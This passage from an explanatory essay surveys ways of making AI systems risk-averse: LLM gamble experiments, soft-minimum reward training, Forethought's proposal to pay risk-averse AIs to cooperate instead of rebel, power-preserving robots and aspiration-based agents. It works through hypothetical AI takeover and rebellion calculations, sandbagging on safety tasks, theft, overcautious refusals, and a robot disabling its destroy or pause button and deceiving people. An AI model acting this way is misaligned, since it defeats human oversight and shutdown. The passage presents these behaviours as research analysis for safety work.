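Two smaller open-weight models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4 percent of neutral throughout. Mikaelson and colleagues aren't sure why the other four became more cautious. They may have picked up the pattern from people, who behave similarly, or from safety training. Someone who tested one of these four with a small investment account would misjudge how it would run a large fund.

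This increase in caution is slower than a fixed exponential function would produce. An exponential curve that gave up 5 percent at $10 would give up 48 percent at $1,000. The maximum is 50 percent, at which point the gamble is worth no more than its worse payoff. The models therefore resemble a function that becomes more cautious gradually over many orders of magnitude, at least for hypothetical bets about money.

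Greater capability didn't make the models more cautious at small stakes. A bet with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing pays 10 tokens on average. GPT-4.1 valued it at 7.6 tokens and GPT-5.1 at 9.3, while GPT-5.6 was effectively risk-neutral. The newer models seem to calculate the average payoff and base their choices on it. But Opus 5 was an exception, and Opus 5.5 was cautious enough to refuse very often, so models don't inevitably become more neutral as they improve.

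### What a rising training schedule shows

Montero and colleagues raised k with the number of training steps, which is not the same as raising caution with capability, because a model doesn't always improve with more steps. When they trained 14-billion-parameter models on a plain average of the rewards, the mean HealthBench score fell from 0.207 at each run's best checkpoint to 0.042 at the end of training. With the soft minimum, it still fell from 0.254 to 0.217. A schedule based on steps would have kept making these models more cautious as they got worse.

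The value given by the rule of thumb for choosing k settled within the first few steps, which gives no sign that the models needed more caution as training went on. A constant penalty on variance also did about as well as the rising soft minimum for the 7-billion-parameter models, finishing at 0.160 against 0.152, but it did worse at the other two sizes.

Model size is a better stand-in for capability. At the end of training, the soft minimum led the average by 0.043 with 3 billion parameters, 0.130 with 7 billion and 0.175 with 14 billion. Caution may therefore help larger models more. But every size used the same schedule, and much of the growth in the lead came from the average collapsing in the larger models, so these results don't show that a larger model needs a higher k.

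Making an AI's level of caution adjustable is probably easier than deciding what that level should be. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single model that takes the desired level of risk aversion as an input. Operators can change the level while the model is in use, without retraining it, even to levels that didn't appear in training.

### AIs that are risk-averse about resources

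In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Thornley and MacAskill also use a curve that flattens as an AI gets richer, but for a different purpose. They argue that companies should train AIs to value each extra unit of money or computing power less than the last, so that an AI would take a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. If the AI's goals turned out to be wrong, people could then pay it to cooperate instead of rebelling.

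They recommend the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth and α sets how risk-averse it is. The soft minimum uses the same exponential curve. There it compares several values within one outcome, and here it compares one quantity across several possible outcomes.

Suppose α is 0.01 per dollar, and the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of winning it the universe and otherwise leaves it with nothing. It also thinks there is a 51 percent chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars. Utility can't exceed 1, so rebellion is worth at most 0.5. Cooperation is worth more when

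0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

A payment of $394 is enough, or about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments by 10 percent a year. If α is 10,000 times smaller, the payment needed rises to about $3.94 million, which could still be affordable for a very productive AI. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would instead want more than half the universe.

Small payments might also discourage an AI from hiding what it can do. Suppose a safety task would cut the AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50 to 49 percent. Forethought calculates that a risk-averse AI with α = 0.01 would do the task for $1.99, while a risk-neutral one would want almost 2 percent of the universe.

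An advantage of the exponential form is that gaining wealth doesn't change which gambles the AI accepts. Adding a fixed amount to its wealth multiplies e^(−αw) by the same factor in every outcome, so an AI with a million dollars turns down the same bets as an AI with one dollar. The AI also rejects a bundle of independent gambles if it would reject each one alone. It rejects any gamble that raises the average of e^(−αw), and a hundred such gambles multiply that average by a hundred factors above 1. Because the function is fixed and the AI maximises the function's expected value, it has none of the switching agent's reasons to want a different rule.

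The protection fails when an AI is nearly certain that a rebellion would succeed. If it thinks a rebellion would work with probability 0.999 and that it would be paid for cooperating with probability 0.99, no payment is enough, because cooperation is worth at most 0.99. Raising α doesn't help, since it changes neither probability. Forethought accepts this limit and hopes to make deals with less powerful AIs. These include the same AI earlier in its training, when it might suspect that an apparent chance to take over was a test. Such AIs could reveal that their goals were wrong or help to align their successors. This kind of caution is most useful before an AI reaches the highest levels of capability.

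More risk aversion can also make an AI behave worse. If an AI can either steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of success or cooperate for a 51 percent chance of $394, it cooperates when its level of risk aversion, α, is 0.01. When α is 0.1, it steals, because stealing has an expected utility of 0.63 and cooperating only 0.51.

The exponential curve is extremely steep below zero, so rare disasters dominate expected utility. With α = 0.01, an outcome of −2,000 has a utility of about −485 million. No gain can have a utility above 1, so even a one-in-100-million chance of that outcome outweighs a near-certainty of any gain. If the AI's only goal were human welfare, it might refuse instructions that carried a tiny risk of a terrible future. Forethought warns that it might even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent something worse, and advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion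 with a goal of maximising welfare. An AI whose goal is to follow instructions within certain limits seems safer, because it would mostly count serious disobedience as a disaster.

Experiments can partly answer whether training can produce such an AI. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) found that training models with 9 to 31 billion parameters on a written description of their character could make them risk-averse in situations unlike those in training. Forethought reports that risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high ones. These tests can't include a real opportunity to take over, which is the case that matters most.

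### Protecting people's power

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) builds caution into the agent's objective. The agent estimates how many different goals each person could achieve, rather than trying to learn what each person wants. It then tries to raise a total that gives extra weight to people with little power.

If a person can choose with certainty among X different goals, their power is log₂ X bits, so two options are worth 1 bit and four are worth 2. The robot maximises the sum of −2^(−power) over all people, which equals the sum of −1/X. This ranks outcomes the same way as a soft minimum of power in bits with k = ln 2, or a power mean of the numbers of options with order −1. Doubling each person's options adds 1 bit to every score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so the rule doesn't move closer to a strict minimum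 as everybody becomes more powerful.

Heitzig and Potham chose this strength so that the robot won't take away somebody's last choice for another person's benefit. Reducing one person from two options to one lowers the total by half a point. Giving more options to another person who already has two raises it by less than half a point, however many they gain. But the protection weakens when several people benefit. If two others go from two options to five each, their gains add 0.6 to the total, which outweighs the loss.

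The robot also chooses its actions at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely, partly to limit the harm from aspects of power that the formula misses. In a small grid world, a locked door blocked a simulated person's way. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and move aside, although it had no information about where the person wanted to go.

Some of the predicted behaviour is less reassuring. The robot might give people false beliefs about one another if that made them cooperate better. It might become more powerful than the people it serves through research only it can understand. If it had a pause button and a destroy button, it would usually disable the destroy button, and it might disable the pause button too if it believed it was very helpful. A more capable robot would probably be more helpful, so this problem could get worse as capability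 rises, however much weight the formula gives to the least powerful person.

### Aiming for enough

An agent could also avoid extreme choices by not maximising anything. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, give an agent a set of acceptable results, which they call an aspiration. For example, somebody might ask for ten apples and oranges in any mixture, at no more than one euro each. The agent only has to make the expected totals of its measures fall inside the set, and it never combines those measures into one score.

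The agent plans one step at a time. For each possible action and each state that might follow, it sets a new aspiration that it can still meet. It chooses these aspirations so that their probability-weighted average stays inside the original set. Dima and colleagues prove that the method meets any achievable aspiration if the agent has an accurate model of a finite environment in which no state can recur.

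Suppose the aspiration in the linear budget is for A and B each to score between 5 and 6. The agent needs between 7.5 and 9 units, whether it has 10 or a million. A larger budget doesn't change the outcome, so nobody has to measure capability or adjust a parameter. The drawback is that the agent leaves the rest of a large budget unused until somebody asks for more.

With so much to spare, the agent can meet the aspiration through many different actions, and the method favours the more conservative ones. It needs a preference like this because the aspiration covers only expected totals. A coin toss between (11, 0) and (0, 11) has expected scores of (5.5, 5.5) and so meets the aspiration, even though one value is certain to get nothing.

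A limited request can also have unlimited consequences. Somebody could ask one agent to write a detailed plan for making as much money as possible, and ask another to carry it out. Each agent would have a task it could finish, but together they would be maximising profit.
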